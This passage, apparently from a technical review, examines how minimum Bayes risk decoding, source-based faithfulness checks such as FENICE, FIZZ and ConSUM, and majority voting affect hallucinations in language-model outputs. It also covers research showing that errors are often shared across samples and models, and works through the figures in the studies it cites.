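On the pools that Eikema and colleagues built, clustering raised the share of choices that were also best within their own group by 37 percentage points with BERTScore and 28 with BLEURT. Structure embeddings did slightly better, and the cut-off added 12 and 6 points. Results on ordinary instructions were less consistent. An AI judge compared answers from OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with answers from GPT-4o on the MT-Bench benchmark. The cut-off raised OLMo 2's win rate from 76.3% to 90.0% on single-turn questions but lowered it from 71.3% to 70.0% in longer conversations. The benchmark has only 80 questions, so the single-turn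 gain amounts to 11 answers.

These changes could also affect hallucinated content, although Eikema and colleagues did not measure it. In the earlier example of a false sentence repeated almost verbatim, varied but supported outputs needed more than 72% of the pool to win. If a cut-off set the utility between the two groups to zero, the supported outputs would need about 63%. If clustering separated the groups perfectly, they would need only a simple majority. But a cut-off that is too high would also remove the agreement among the supported outputs, and the false sentence would win. Clusters based on format or tone would not separate true answers from false ones.

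### Building an answer from its parts

Tomov and colleagues go further with a task-aware version of MBR decoding. It converts each output into a structure suited to the task, such as a label, a set of answers or a graph of relations, and compares those structures. It then calculates the structure with the lowest expected loss, which does not have to match any sampled output.

For a set of answers, the loss is the number of items wrongly included or left out. If an item appears in a share s of the samples, including it has an expected loss of 1 − s and omitting it has one of s. The best set therefore contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. The same rule applies to summaries once a program has converted them into relations such as "Paris, is the capital of, France".

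This avoids accepting or rejecting a whole output because of one detail, and wording no longer matters if the conversion works. But it can also remove every answer. If three samples respectively name the Pacific, the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean as the ocean bordering the United States, no item appears in half the samples, so the rule returns an empty set and loses the two true answers along with the false one. The empty set has an expected loss of 1, compared with 1.33 for any single ocean.

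Tomov and colleagues compared the constructed answers with ordinary selection by the same loss, using 20 samples per input. The table shows the average number of wrong or missing items on questions with several answers (lower is better) and the AlignScore of news summaries, an automatic measure of factual consistency (higher is better).

| Model | Item errors, selected | Item errors, constructed | AlignScore, selected | AlignScore, constructed |
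|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.838 | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.674 | 0.601 | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.840 | 0.863 |

Construction improved both measures for all four models, but F1 on the same questions rose by no more than 0.006. Part of the reduction in item errors therefore probably comes from leaving out uncertain answers, which raises F1 less. On trivia questions with one answer, the method reduces to majority voting and performed about as well as beam search.

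Converting text into relations adds a new source of error. If the program that extracts relations drops a "not", the comparison will treat a claim and its denial as the same. For a summary, the best relations must also be turned back into text, which Tomov and colleagues acknowledge may not always be feasible. They recommend the method mainly for tasks where the structured answer is more useful than the wording.

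## Adding a check against the source

Every utility function discussed so far compares one output with another. Agreement among outputs is only indirect evidence that they are faithful to a source text, because it is reliable only if the hallucinated content differs from one output to the next.

Suppose an article says that a clinic treated 40 patients, and 12 of 16 sampled summaries give the number as 90. MBR decoding will probably return one of those 12. A program that compared each summary with the article could reject all 12. It could also keep a true detail that appears in only one summary, which MBR decoding tends to lose.

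Source-based metrics compare an output with its source, which is difficult. Chen and Eger (2022) point out in *MENLI* that the two texts are in different languages in translation and differ greatly in length in summarization. These metrics therefore make mistakes of their own, and agreement among outputs might correct some of them.

### Replacing suspect translations

Early work on translation used source checks to repair individual outputs. Guerreiro and colleagues built DeHallucinator, which keeps most translations unchanged but generates ten alternatives when a translation's average log-probability per token is unusually low. It then returns the alternative with the best score from COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs only the source and the translation. It generates the alternatives using beam search with dropout, which disables random parts of the network so that each run can produce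 a different translation.

Annotators judged 200 flagged German–English translations before and after replacement. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third of its original level. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that most hallucinations come from bad luck during generation rather than a deep defect in the model. Translations entirely unrelated to the source were the hardest to repair.

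COMET-QE worked well here even though it detects hallucinations poorly. If the system had required a low COMET-QE score before flagging a translation, it would have missed nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability found. COMET-QE hardly distinguishes a hallucination from a milder error, but choosing the best of ten alternatives mainly requires recognizing a good translation.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) used the same translation model to compare COMET-QE with two other ways of choosing among ten alternative translations. LaBSE converts sentences from different languages into comparable vectors, so it can measure how close a translation is to its source. ALTI, which needs no outside model, estimates how much the source contributed to each translated token, compared with the tokens already generated. Three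 annotators labeled the results for 200 sentences, chosen so that about half of the original translations were hallucinations.

| Translation chosen by | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 53% | 20% |
| COMET-QE | 22% | 54% |
| ALTI | 22% | 49% |
| LaBSE | 16% | 56% |

Some of the improvement over the original system probably comes from generating new outputs, whatever method is used to choose among them. The annotators did not label randomly chosen alternatives, so the study can't separate that effect from the effect of the source check. LaBSE's six-point advantage over the other two methods was statistically significant and is better evidence that the choice of metric matters.

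Neither study compared source-based selection with MBR decoding on the same alternatives. Guerreiro and colleagues tested agreement as a detector by measuring how closely a translation resembled ten alternatives. This measure detected many of the hallucinations, but log-probability detected more. A later experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Choosing the sample most similar in meaning to the source removed slightly more hallucinations than MBR decoding did.

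### How FENICE, FIZZ and MENLI score a summary

A summary can be faithful except for one detail, so comparing the whole summary with the article may miss the error. FENICE and FIZZ break the summary into short claims and use an entailment model to check each claim against the article.

Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, describe the following procedure:

1. A language model lists the claims in the summary.
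2. For each claim and each sentence of the article, an entailment model estimates the probability that the sentence implies the claim and subtracts the probability that it contradicts it. The claim keeps its highest score.
3. The program replaces expressions such as "the 24-years-old player" in the best-matching sentence with other mentions of the same person, and scores the claim again.
4. If the score is still below 0.8, the program compares the claim with five-sentence passages and with the whole article.
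5. The average over all claims is the summary's score.

*FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) follows a similar plan but gives the summary the score of its weakest claim. It uses only the probability of entailment and considers passages of at most three sentences. It also discards claims that the summary itself does not imply, such as "The mass is a noun", which a language model produced when splitting up a sentence about a mass rising above sea level.

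If nine claims score 0.95 and one invented claim scores 0.05, the average is 0.86 but the minimum is 0.05. FIZZ uses the minimum, so it is much more sensitive than an average to a single invented claim, but also to a single mistake by the entailment model. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the claim "The tweet was about a rocket landing" scored only 0.33, which could cause FIZZ to reject a faithful summary. Longer summaries also contain more claims, any of which can lower the score.

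Both metrics are moderately accurate. On AggreFact, a collection of news summaries with human labels, FIZZ had an average balanced accuracy of 71.2%, and FENICE had 70.0% with its smaller claim extractor. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful summaries a metric accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects, so guessing would score 50%.

MENLI uses entailment to compare a candidate with a reference. Chen and Eger tested whether such metrics score a paraphrase of a reference above a near-copy containing one error. In translation, their two entailment metrics did so 85% and 87% of the time, compared with 65% for BERTScore and 33% for BLEU.

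For summaries, Chen and Eger got the best results by taking the probability that the candidate implies the reference and subtracting the probability that it contradicts the reference. Scoring in this direction rewards coverage and penalizes contradictions, but it can hardly detect unsupported additions, such as the two deaths in the earlier Bern clinic example.

### How ConSUM combines agreement with a source check

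Soetedjo and colleagues combine MENLI with FENICE or FIZZ in a method called ConSUM, short for "Consistency and Consensus in Summarization". It works as follows:

1. Generate 16 candidate summaries.
2. Draw 64 pseudo-references with epsilon sampling.
3. Compute each candidate's average MENLI score against the 64 pseudo-references. This is ordinary MBR decoding.
4. Score each candidate against the article with FENICE or FIZZ.
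5. Convert both sets of scores to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a candidate is above or below the mean.
6. Return the candidate with the highest weighted sum.

The final score is

score(h) = w × Z(agreement) + (1 − w) × Z(source score)

The weight w ranges from 0, which uses only the source check, to 1, which uses only agreement. Soetedjo and colleagues tried five weights and chose 0.75 based on an average of quality and factuality metrics. The best weight depended on the dataset and the source-based metric. On XSum, it was 0.25 with FENICE and 1 with FIZZ.

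A weight of 0.75 on agreement limits what the source check can correct. In the clinic article example, 12 of the 16 summaries have the wrong number and 4 have the right one. If the summaries are otherwise equivalent, most of the pseudo-references also have the wrong number, and the source check is perfect, then each set of scores has only two values, which are 2.31 standard deviations apart after conversion. Agreement puts the wrong number ahead by 0.75 × 2.31, or 1.73, and the source check puts the right number ahead by 0.25 × 2.31, or 0.58, so a summary with the wrong number is selected. Any agreement weight above 0.5 gives the same result in this simplified case, although differences in wording and content complicate real pools.

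Z-scores also discard the size of the original differences. If all 16 candidates have FENICE scores between 0.97 and 0.99, converting them to z-scores stretches this range to the same scale as a range from 0.2 to 0.9, so a trivial difference can count as much as a serious one.

### Results with FENICE as the source check

Soetedjo and colleagues tested the method on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The table shows FIZZ scores (0 to 100) with FENICE as the source check. The epsilon and diverse beam rows are averages over three summarization models (BART, PEGASUS and T5), and the baseline is each method's output without reranking. The oracle is the candidate with the highest FIZZ score.

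| Dataset and candidates | Baseline | Agreement alone | Both | Source check alone | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, epsilon | 39.36 | 47.26 | 52.44 | 55.83 | 84.22 |
| CNN/DailyMail, diverse beam | 68.44 | 60.60 | 65.85 | 68.89 | 92.69 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama-3 | 24.98 | 24.73 | 28.50 | 31.12 | 55.71 |
| XSum, epsilon | 16.91 | 26.21 | 27.79 | 28.84 | 51.10 |
| XSum, diverse beam | 25.05 | 22.90 | 27.51 | 33.23 | 58.15 |
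| XSum, Llama-3 | 22.11 | 21.42 | 24.35 | 27.38 | 50.80 |

The source check alone did best in all six settings, and adding agreement to it lowered the score every time. Agreement alone beat the baseline only with epsilon sampling, and it gave no improvement with Llama-3.

Diverse beam search probably suffered because the pseudo-references came from epsilon sampling. It is doubtful that an already fairly faithful candidate is better for resembling a noisier set of summaries. MENLI's tendency to reward coverage may also have contributed. Soetedjo and colleagues found a slight positive correlation between MENLI scores and summary length, and a longer summary contains more claims that FIZZ could reject.

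Summary length also complicates comparisons between rows. On CNN/DailyMail, T5's summaries averaged 89 tokens with epsilon sampling but only 21 with diverse beam search. When selecting from diverse beam candidates by agreement alone, T5 scored 76.46, while PEGASUS, whose summaries averaged 73 tokens, scored 48.71. Some of the high average for diverse beam search may reflect very short summaries. The same caution applies to ordinary beam search, which scored 72.28 on CNN/DailyMail without any reranking. Among selections from the epsilon samples, only the oracle scored higher.

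### Does agreement improve the source check?

Soetedjo and colleagues argue for combining the signals because a source-based metric can overlook specific errors, and selecting outputs with any single metric favors those that fit its biases. Pseudo-references could expose a claim that the source-based metric wrongly accepts. The paper's results with FENICE don't support this argument, but the evaluator, FIZZ, shares most of FENICE's design. It may therefore share some of FENICE's errors and favor the summaries that FENICE selects.

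The reverse experiment gave agreement a better result. Here FIZZ provides the source check and FENICE evaluates the selected summaries.

| Dataset and candidates | Baseline | Source check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, epsilon | 95.52 | 98.39 | 98.45 |
| CNN/DailyMail, diverse beam | 97.02 | 97.66 | 97.80 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama-3 | 98.43 | 98.89 | 98.90 |
| XSum, epsilon | 45.67 | 64.70 | 66.68 |
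| XSum, diverse beam | 54.74 | 65.08 | 65.54 |
| XSum, Llama-3 | 88.04 | 90.41 | 90.36 |

The combination did better in five of the six settings, and four of those differences were statistically significant. Only the gain on XSum with epsilon sampling was larger than half a point. Agreement may help FIZZ more than FENICE because FIZZ's score depends on the weakest claim, which makes it noisier than an average. Using FENICE as the evaluator may also favor agreement, since FENICE and MENLI both subtract contradiction from entailment and use related neural networks.

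MENLI's scores reverse the order found with FIZZ. On CNN/DailyMail with epsilon sampling, its entailment score against the journalists' summaries was 4.46 for the baseline, 5.96 for FENICE alone, 10.44 for the combination and 11.29 for agreement alone. This evidence is largely circular because MENLI was also the utility function used in selection. Comparing the selected summaries with human-written ones makes the test somewhat more independent, but the metric bias that Kovacs and colleagues found in translation is still a risk.

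UniEval, which rates coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, was not used in the selection. On CNN/DailyMail with epsilon sampling, FENICE alone scored 85.18 on UniEval, the combination 83.34, agreement alone 81.41 and the baseline 81.37. With the other two kinds of candidates on that dataset, the four scores were within a point of one another. These results give no clear reason to add agreement to FENICE, although UniEval's overall score covers more than factual accuracy.

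A source check should help most when the model is usually wrong. Suppose the check accepts 70% of faithful summaries and 30% of unfaithful ones, roughly the accuracy of FENICE and FIZZ. If 80% of the candidates are faithful, a randomly chosen accepted candidate is faithful 90% of the time, and choosing by agreement could do at least as well. If only 30% are faithful, a randomly chosen accepted candidate is faithful half the time, while choosing by agreement would usually fail if the unfaithful candidates shared the same error. ConSUM gives agreement three quarters of the weight in every case.

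### What the oracle gap means

With epsilon sampling on CNN/DailyMail, the oracle's FIZZ score was 84.22, compared with 55.83 for FENICE alone. Soetedjo and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that selection could still improve substantially. The pools contained summaries with much higher FIZZ scores than those selected, so candidate quality was not the only limit.

But this oracle does not identify which summaries are faithful. FIZZ needs only the article, so a system can reach the oracle score by selecting with FIZZ. The 28-point gap therefore reflects how often FENICE and FIZZ rank different candidates first, even though both check claims against the same article. Choosing the highest of 16 imperfect scores also favors summaries whose FIZZ scores are too high, so the room for improvement is probably smaller than the gap. On XSum, even the oracle averaged only 51.10 with epsilon sampling.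 Many of those pools probably had no candidate with a high FIZZ score, and no weighting of the two signals would fix that.

### Human ratings

Soetedjo and colleagues also had crowd workers rate summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles. BART generated the summaries with diverse beam search, and three workers per article rated each one from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
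| Human-written reference | 4.57 | 3.32 |
| Baseline | 4.79 | 4.19 |
| Agreement alone | 4.74 | 4.31 |
| Agreement and FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 |
| Agreement and FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 |

The combination with FENICE had the highest factuality rating, but it beat the baseline by only 0.08 points. If the 150 ratings for each system were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Soetedjo and colleagues report no significance test for the ratings. The baseline was also only 0.21 points below the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

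The workers also ranked the five summaries of each article. The reported average rank correlation was 0.703, but this overstates agreement among the raters because it includes only the two workers who agreed most on each article. Random rankings would average roughly 0.3 by the same method.

A study of this size could detect a large improvement or loss in factuality, and it found neither. The difference between agreement alone and the baseline was only 0.05, too small to establish that agreement made the summaries less faithful. The study also can't show whether agreement adds anything to a source check, because the workers never rated summaries selected by FENICE or FIZZ alone.

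## Errors that the samples share

Checking the samples against a source document can reject an error that most of them repeat, but many questions come without a source document. For those questions, the improvement in factuality from MBR decoding depends on how often a model, or a group of models, makes the same mistake in every sample.

### Arbitrary and stable errors

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe asking a language model for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They call this kind of error a confabulation, a false claim that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and distinguish it from an error that a model makes consistently, for example because its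 training data contained a common misconception.

Their method detects confabulations by measuring how much the meaning of an answer varies. It samples ten answers and groups two together if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, which is minus the sum of p × ln(p), where p is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

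Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy as a detector of wrong answers on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for the best alternative. They concluded that confabulations were a main category of error in the models they tested, which included Llama 2 and Falcon. They also state that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

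MBR decoding has the same limitation, because by the two-group condition a stable error will usually win.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common the most extreme stable errors are. They tested nine models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. For each question, they generated one answer with greedy decoding and 15 more by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

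No utility function can correct a self-consistent error, because the pool contains no other answer. The definition leaves out many errors that MBR decoding would get wrong. A single correct sample among the 15 excludes a question from the count, although MBR decoding would still easily select the false answer. However, a temperature of 0.5 makes samples more alike than ordinary random sampling, so some of these errors might vary across samples at a temperature of one.

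Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors have nearly zero entropy and correct answers can't have much less. Other detectors also got worse, which is more informative. The average token log-probability scored between 0.65 and 0.86 on varying errors but only between 0.46 and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A classifier trained on the model's internal states did better on self-consistent errors, scoring between 0.75 and 0.86. Adding the internal states of a second model that read the same answer raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93.

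### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Most wrong answers are partly consistent across samples, so users need to know how far they can trust a given level of agreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each participant drew 50 samples per question and measured agreement as the share that gave the most common answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

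Majority answers were more often correct when agreement was higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model and test. GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the highest agreement on GPQA but was not the most accurate. Its agreement averaged 0.89 and its majority answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 0.82 and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. In 77% of the GPQA results, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. For 28% of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement.

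Part of this agreement came from the format of the test. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Agreement on a letter can therefore reflect position bias, which has no direct equivalent in a summary or a biography.

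GPT-4.1 is also an older model, and the course did not record which versions the participants used. Ding later repeated part of the comparison with a recorded version, and GPT-4.1 again showed more agreement than the mini model at equal accuracy. A small test of Anthropic's Claude models gave a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same level of agreement.

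These results are more relevant to deciding whether to trust an answer than to choosing one, because the correlations compare agreement across different questions, while MBR decoding compares answers to the same question. A majority vote can improve on a single sample even if the size of the majority is a poor guide to whether the majority is right.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same GPT-4.1 data to examine why wrong samples agree. For each run of 50 samples, they used the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in runs whose majority answer was wrong. The simulated draws reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five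 open-weight models tested separately, they reproduced essentially all of it.

The remainder for GPT-4.1 could come from differences between runs, such as the participants' different prompts. A simulation in which preferences varied from run to run more than accounted for this remainder. On this evidence, wrong samples agree mostly because each is drawn separately from a distribution that favors a wrong answer. Drawing more samples therefore only confirms that preference, as in the earlier example of the false date.

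Changing the prompt can change the distribution that the samples come from. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) measured consistency across prompts and found more than 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination. An error that is stable under one wording may therefore vary under another, although correct answers may vary too. They also found that hallucination detectors detect consistency rather than correctness.

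### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Wang and colleagues justified majority voting by assuming that faulty lines of reasoning rarely reach the same answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested how reasoning affects wrong answers. The main comparison used two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning. Because the same model gave both sets of answers, differences in training could not explain the result. The full study drew eight samples per problem from each of eight model configurations on 1,171 problems, or 74,944 samples in total.

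Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, chosen at random, are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers, and answer a appears nₐ times among them, the probability is

C = sum over a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

For example, if three of five wrong answers are identical and the other two are unique, C is 6/20, or 0.3. The table gives the average C over problems with at least two wrong answers. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics tests with open answers, while GPQA Diamond has four answer options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten.

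| Test | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. The same was true in all nine comparisons with enough data when Althoubi looked only at problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. This restriction addresses the possibility that reasoning solves the easier problems and leaves a different set of errors.

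Voting was no less useful overall with reasoning, because reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, fewer than half the samples were correct on 13.6% of problems with reasoning and 36.9% without. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. When only a minority of samples were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

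Althoubi also tried to recover correct minority answers by giving more weight to answers with higher confidence scores. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than plain voting. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability of the final answer was associated with correct answers without reasoning but with wrong answers when the model used reasoning.

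### Different models, same mistakes

If different models made different errors, combining them would solve much of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models on 12,032 questions and the other from 71 models on 14,042. When both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average in the first collection, where random choice would give 12.7%, and 60% in the second, where it would give 33%.

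Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The study does not establish the cause, but one possibility is that stronger models avoid the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions where one wrong option is especially plausible.

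Kim and colleagues also showed that shared errors distort evaluation. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the key contained the same mistake. An AI judge without a reliable answer key could likewise miss an error that it shares with the system under test.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama answered correctly, and they counted an error as shared only if Llama repeated it in every sample. Open-ended questions also allow more wrong answers than questions with four options.

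Ding reports a small comparison of models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both gave wrong majority answers to 15 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong, and the same one as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. The agreement expected by chance was between 27% and 38%, after allowing for each model's preference for certain letters. The result for Opus was not statistically significant.

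In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured how shared errors affect a vote. They gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without internet access. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chance would give 33% if this figure compares pairs of models, and more if it is the share choosing the most popular wrong option.

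A majority vote among all 15 models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models' average accuracy was 0.746, and a majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models in the study by Manrique and colleagues and scored almost ten percentage points above the average model, so their conclusion that it does not help is too strong. It did this even though it gave the weakest models, with accuracies below 0.60, the same weight as the strongest. Voting is a better choice than picking a model at random, but a worse one than using the best model alone if you already know which it is.

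Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. Two asked about a resolution that the models had not received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one contained an answer option that contradicted itself. Errors on such questions make models look more alike than they are, but these questions can't account for most of the 210 that at least one model got wrong.

### What carries over to long text

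Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions or answers of a few words. Fixed options make shared errors more likely because there are few ways to be wrong and test writers usually choose wrong answers that look plausible. In the Qwen3 results, two wrong answers matched between 59% and 77% of the time with fixed options, but only 10% to 26% of the time on AIME. Match rates for short answers are therefore poor estimates for long text.

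The distinction between arbitrary and stable errors still applies, but to each claim separately. Sampled biographies of one person might all give the same wrong birthplace but each name a different wrong employer. Farquhar and colleagues tested a claim-by-claim version of semantic entropy on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

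Some researchers check claims by asking the model questions instead of regenerating sentences, because a new sentence might cover a different topic. One sample might describe a person's family and another their profession, which looks like disagreement although neither contradicts the other. The same problem affects MBR decoding on long text, where variation in content can make it hard to tell a stable claim from an arbitrary one. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, also ask about individual facts, and they compare the answers both within one model and across models. They report higher accuracy than comparable detectors, but an error that all the models share would pass this check too.

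A long source document can also cause samples to share errors. *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (Byerly, 2024) found that voting amplified errors related to position in long inputs. If a model tends to neglect one part of a report, every summary it samples may omit or misstate the same fact. The free-text part of the Colombian law test shows that models that are accurate on multiple-choice questions can still be inaccurate in prose. No model's written answers averaged above 0.45 for correctness, but the test did not measure how often the models made the same mistake in prose.

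### How many independent samples a pool is worth

In the theory behind HUMBR, Meta's system for drafting interpretations of regulations, Fang and colleagues try to account for errors that samples share. They suppose that K models each produce M samples and that each sample is wrong with probability μ. They also assume that the errors of two samples from the same model have a correlation of ρ, while errors from different models are independent.

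Count a wrong sample as 1 and a correct one as 0. Each sample then has a variance of μ(1 − μ), and each pair from the same model has a covariance of ρμ(1 − μ). One model has M samples and M(M − 1) ordered pairs, so its number of wrong samples has a variance of

M × μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

Because the models are independent, their variances add up. Dividing the total by (KM)² gives the variance of the share of wrong samples in the whole pool:

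μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (M − 1)ρ] / (KM)

For n independent samples, the variance would be μ(1 − μ)/n. The effective sample size is the value of n that makes the two equal:

N_eff = KM / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

With four models and four samples from each, N_eff is 16 if ρ is 0, 6.4 if ρ is 0.5 and 4 if ρ is 1. As M grows, N_eff approaches K/ρ, so four models can never provide more than the equivalent of eight independent samples when ρ is 0.5.

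The errors are correlated because a model is more likely to be wrong on some questions than on others, not because one sample influences another. The correlation ρ is 0 if a model is wrong 10% of the time on every question, and 1 if it is always wrong on 10% of questions and always right on the rest. HUMBR samples each model at four temperatures to reduce the correlation, but a likely error can still appear in most samples after the temperature changes, as with the false date.

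### The chance that wrong samples fill the pool

Fang and colleagues also calculate how often wrong samples make up a large majority. They assume that each model's error rate on a given question, π, comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are

a = μ(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1)

Given π, the number of wrong samples among M follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over all values of π gives the beta-binomial distribution, where B is the beta function and "M choose z" is the number of ways to pick z samples out of M:

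P(z wrong) = (M choose z) × B(z + a, M − z + b) / B(a, b)

In their example, the average error rate is 0.1 and the correlation is 0.5, a value they call realistic. This gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The table compares the result for four samples from one model with that for independent samples.

| Wrong samples out of 4 | Independent | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.6% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 8.3% |
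| 2 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The average number of wrong samples is the same in both columns, but correlated errors make a model about 300 times as likely to get all four samples wrong.

In this theory, the system fails when the share of wrong samples reaches a threshold τ. With τ at 0.7, at least 12 of the 16 samples must be wrong. To find the failure probability, one lists every combination of wrong-sample counts from the four models that totals 12 or more, multiplies the four probabilities in each combination, and adds the products. The exact result is 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ for independent samples and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ with a correlation of 0.5, about 160,000 times higher. Fang and colleagues give approximate values of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. About 44% of the exact figure for correlated samples comes from cases in which three models get every sample wrong and the fourth gets every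 sample right.

They also offer a simpler formula that puts an upper limit on the failure probability:

P_fail ≤ exp[−2 × N_eff × (τ − μ)²]

With N_eff at 6.4, the limit is about 0.01, or 50 times the exact value. Even with unlimited samples from each of the four models, N_eff only reaches 8 and the limit is 0.0032, so the formula can't guarantee their target of 10⁻⁴. That guarantee would take eight models with four samples each.

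Fang and colleagues also rearrange the formula to give the number of samples needed per model:

M ≥ ln(1/ε)(1 − ρ) / [2K(τ − μ)² − ρ ln(1/ε)]

Here ε is the target. In the example, the denominator is negative and the formula gives M ≥ −2.7. No number of samples is enough to meet the target in this case, but a designer could misread the result as meaning that any number is.

HUMBR uses a threshold of 0.8 in production, so at least 13 of the 16 samples would have to be wrong for it to fail. With the same error rate and correlation, the exact sum gives a lower failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the target.

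However, the theory compares the threshold with the share of wrong samples, while HUMBR compares it with the selected output's average similarity to the rest of the pool. In the earlier clinic example, a sentence with the wrong number of patients had a similarity of 0.94 to the correct sentence. Such an output could pass a threshold of 0.8 even if every other sample were right, provided it ranked first. On the other hand, the theory is pessimistic in treating all wrong samples as if they supported one another, even when they make different claims.

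### When every model shares a false belief

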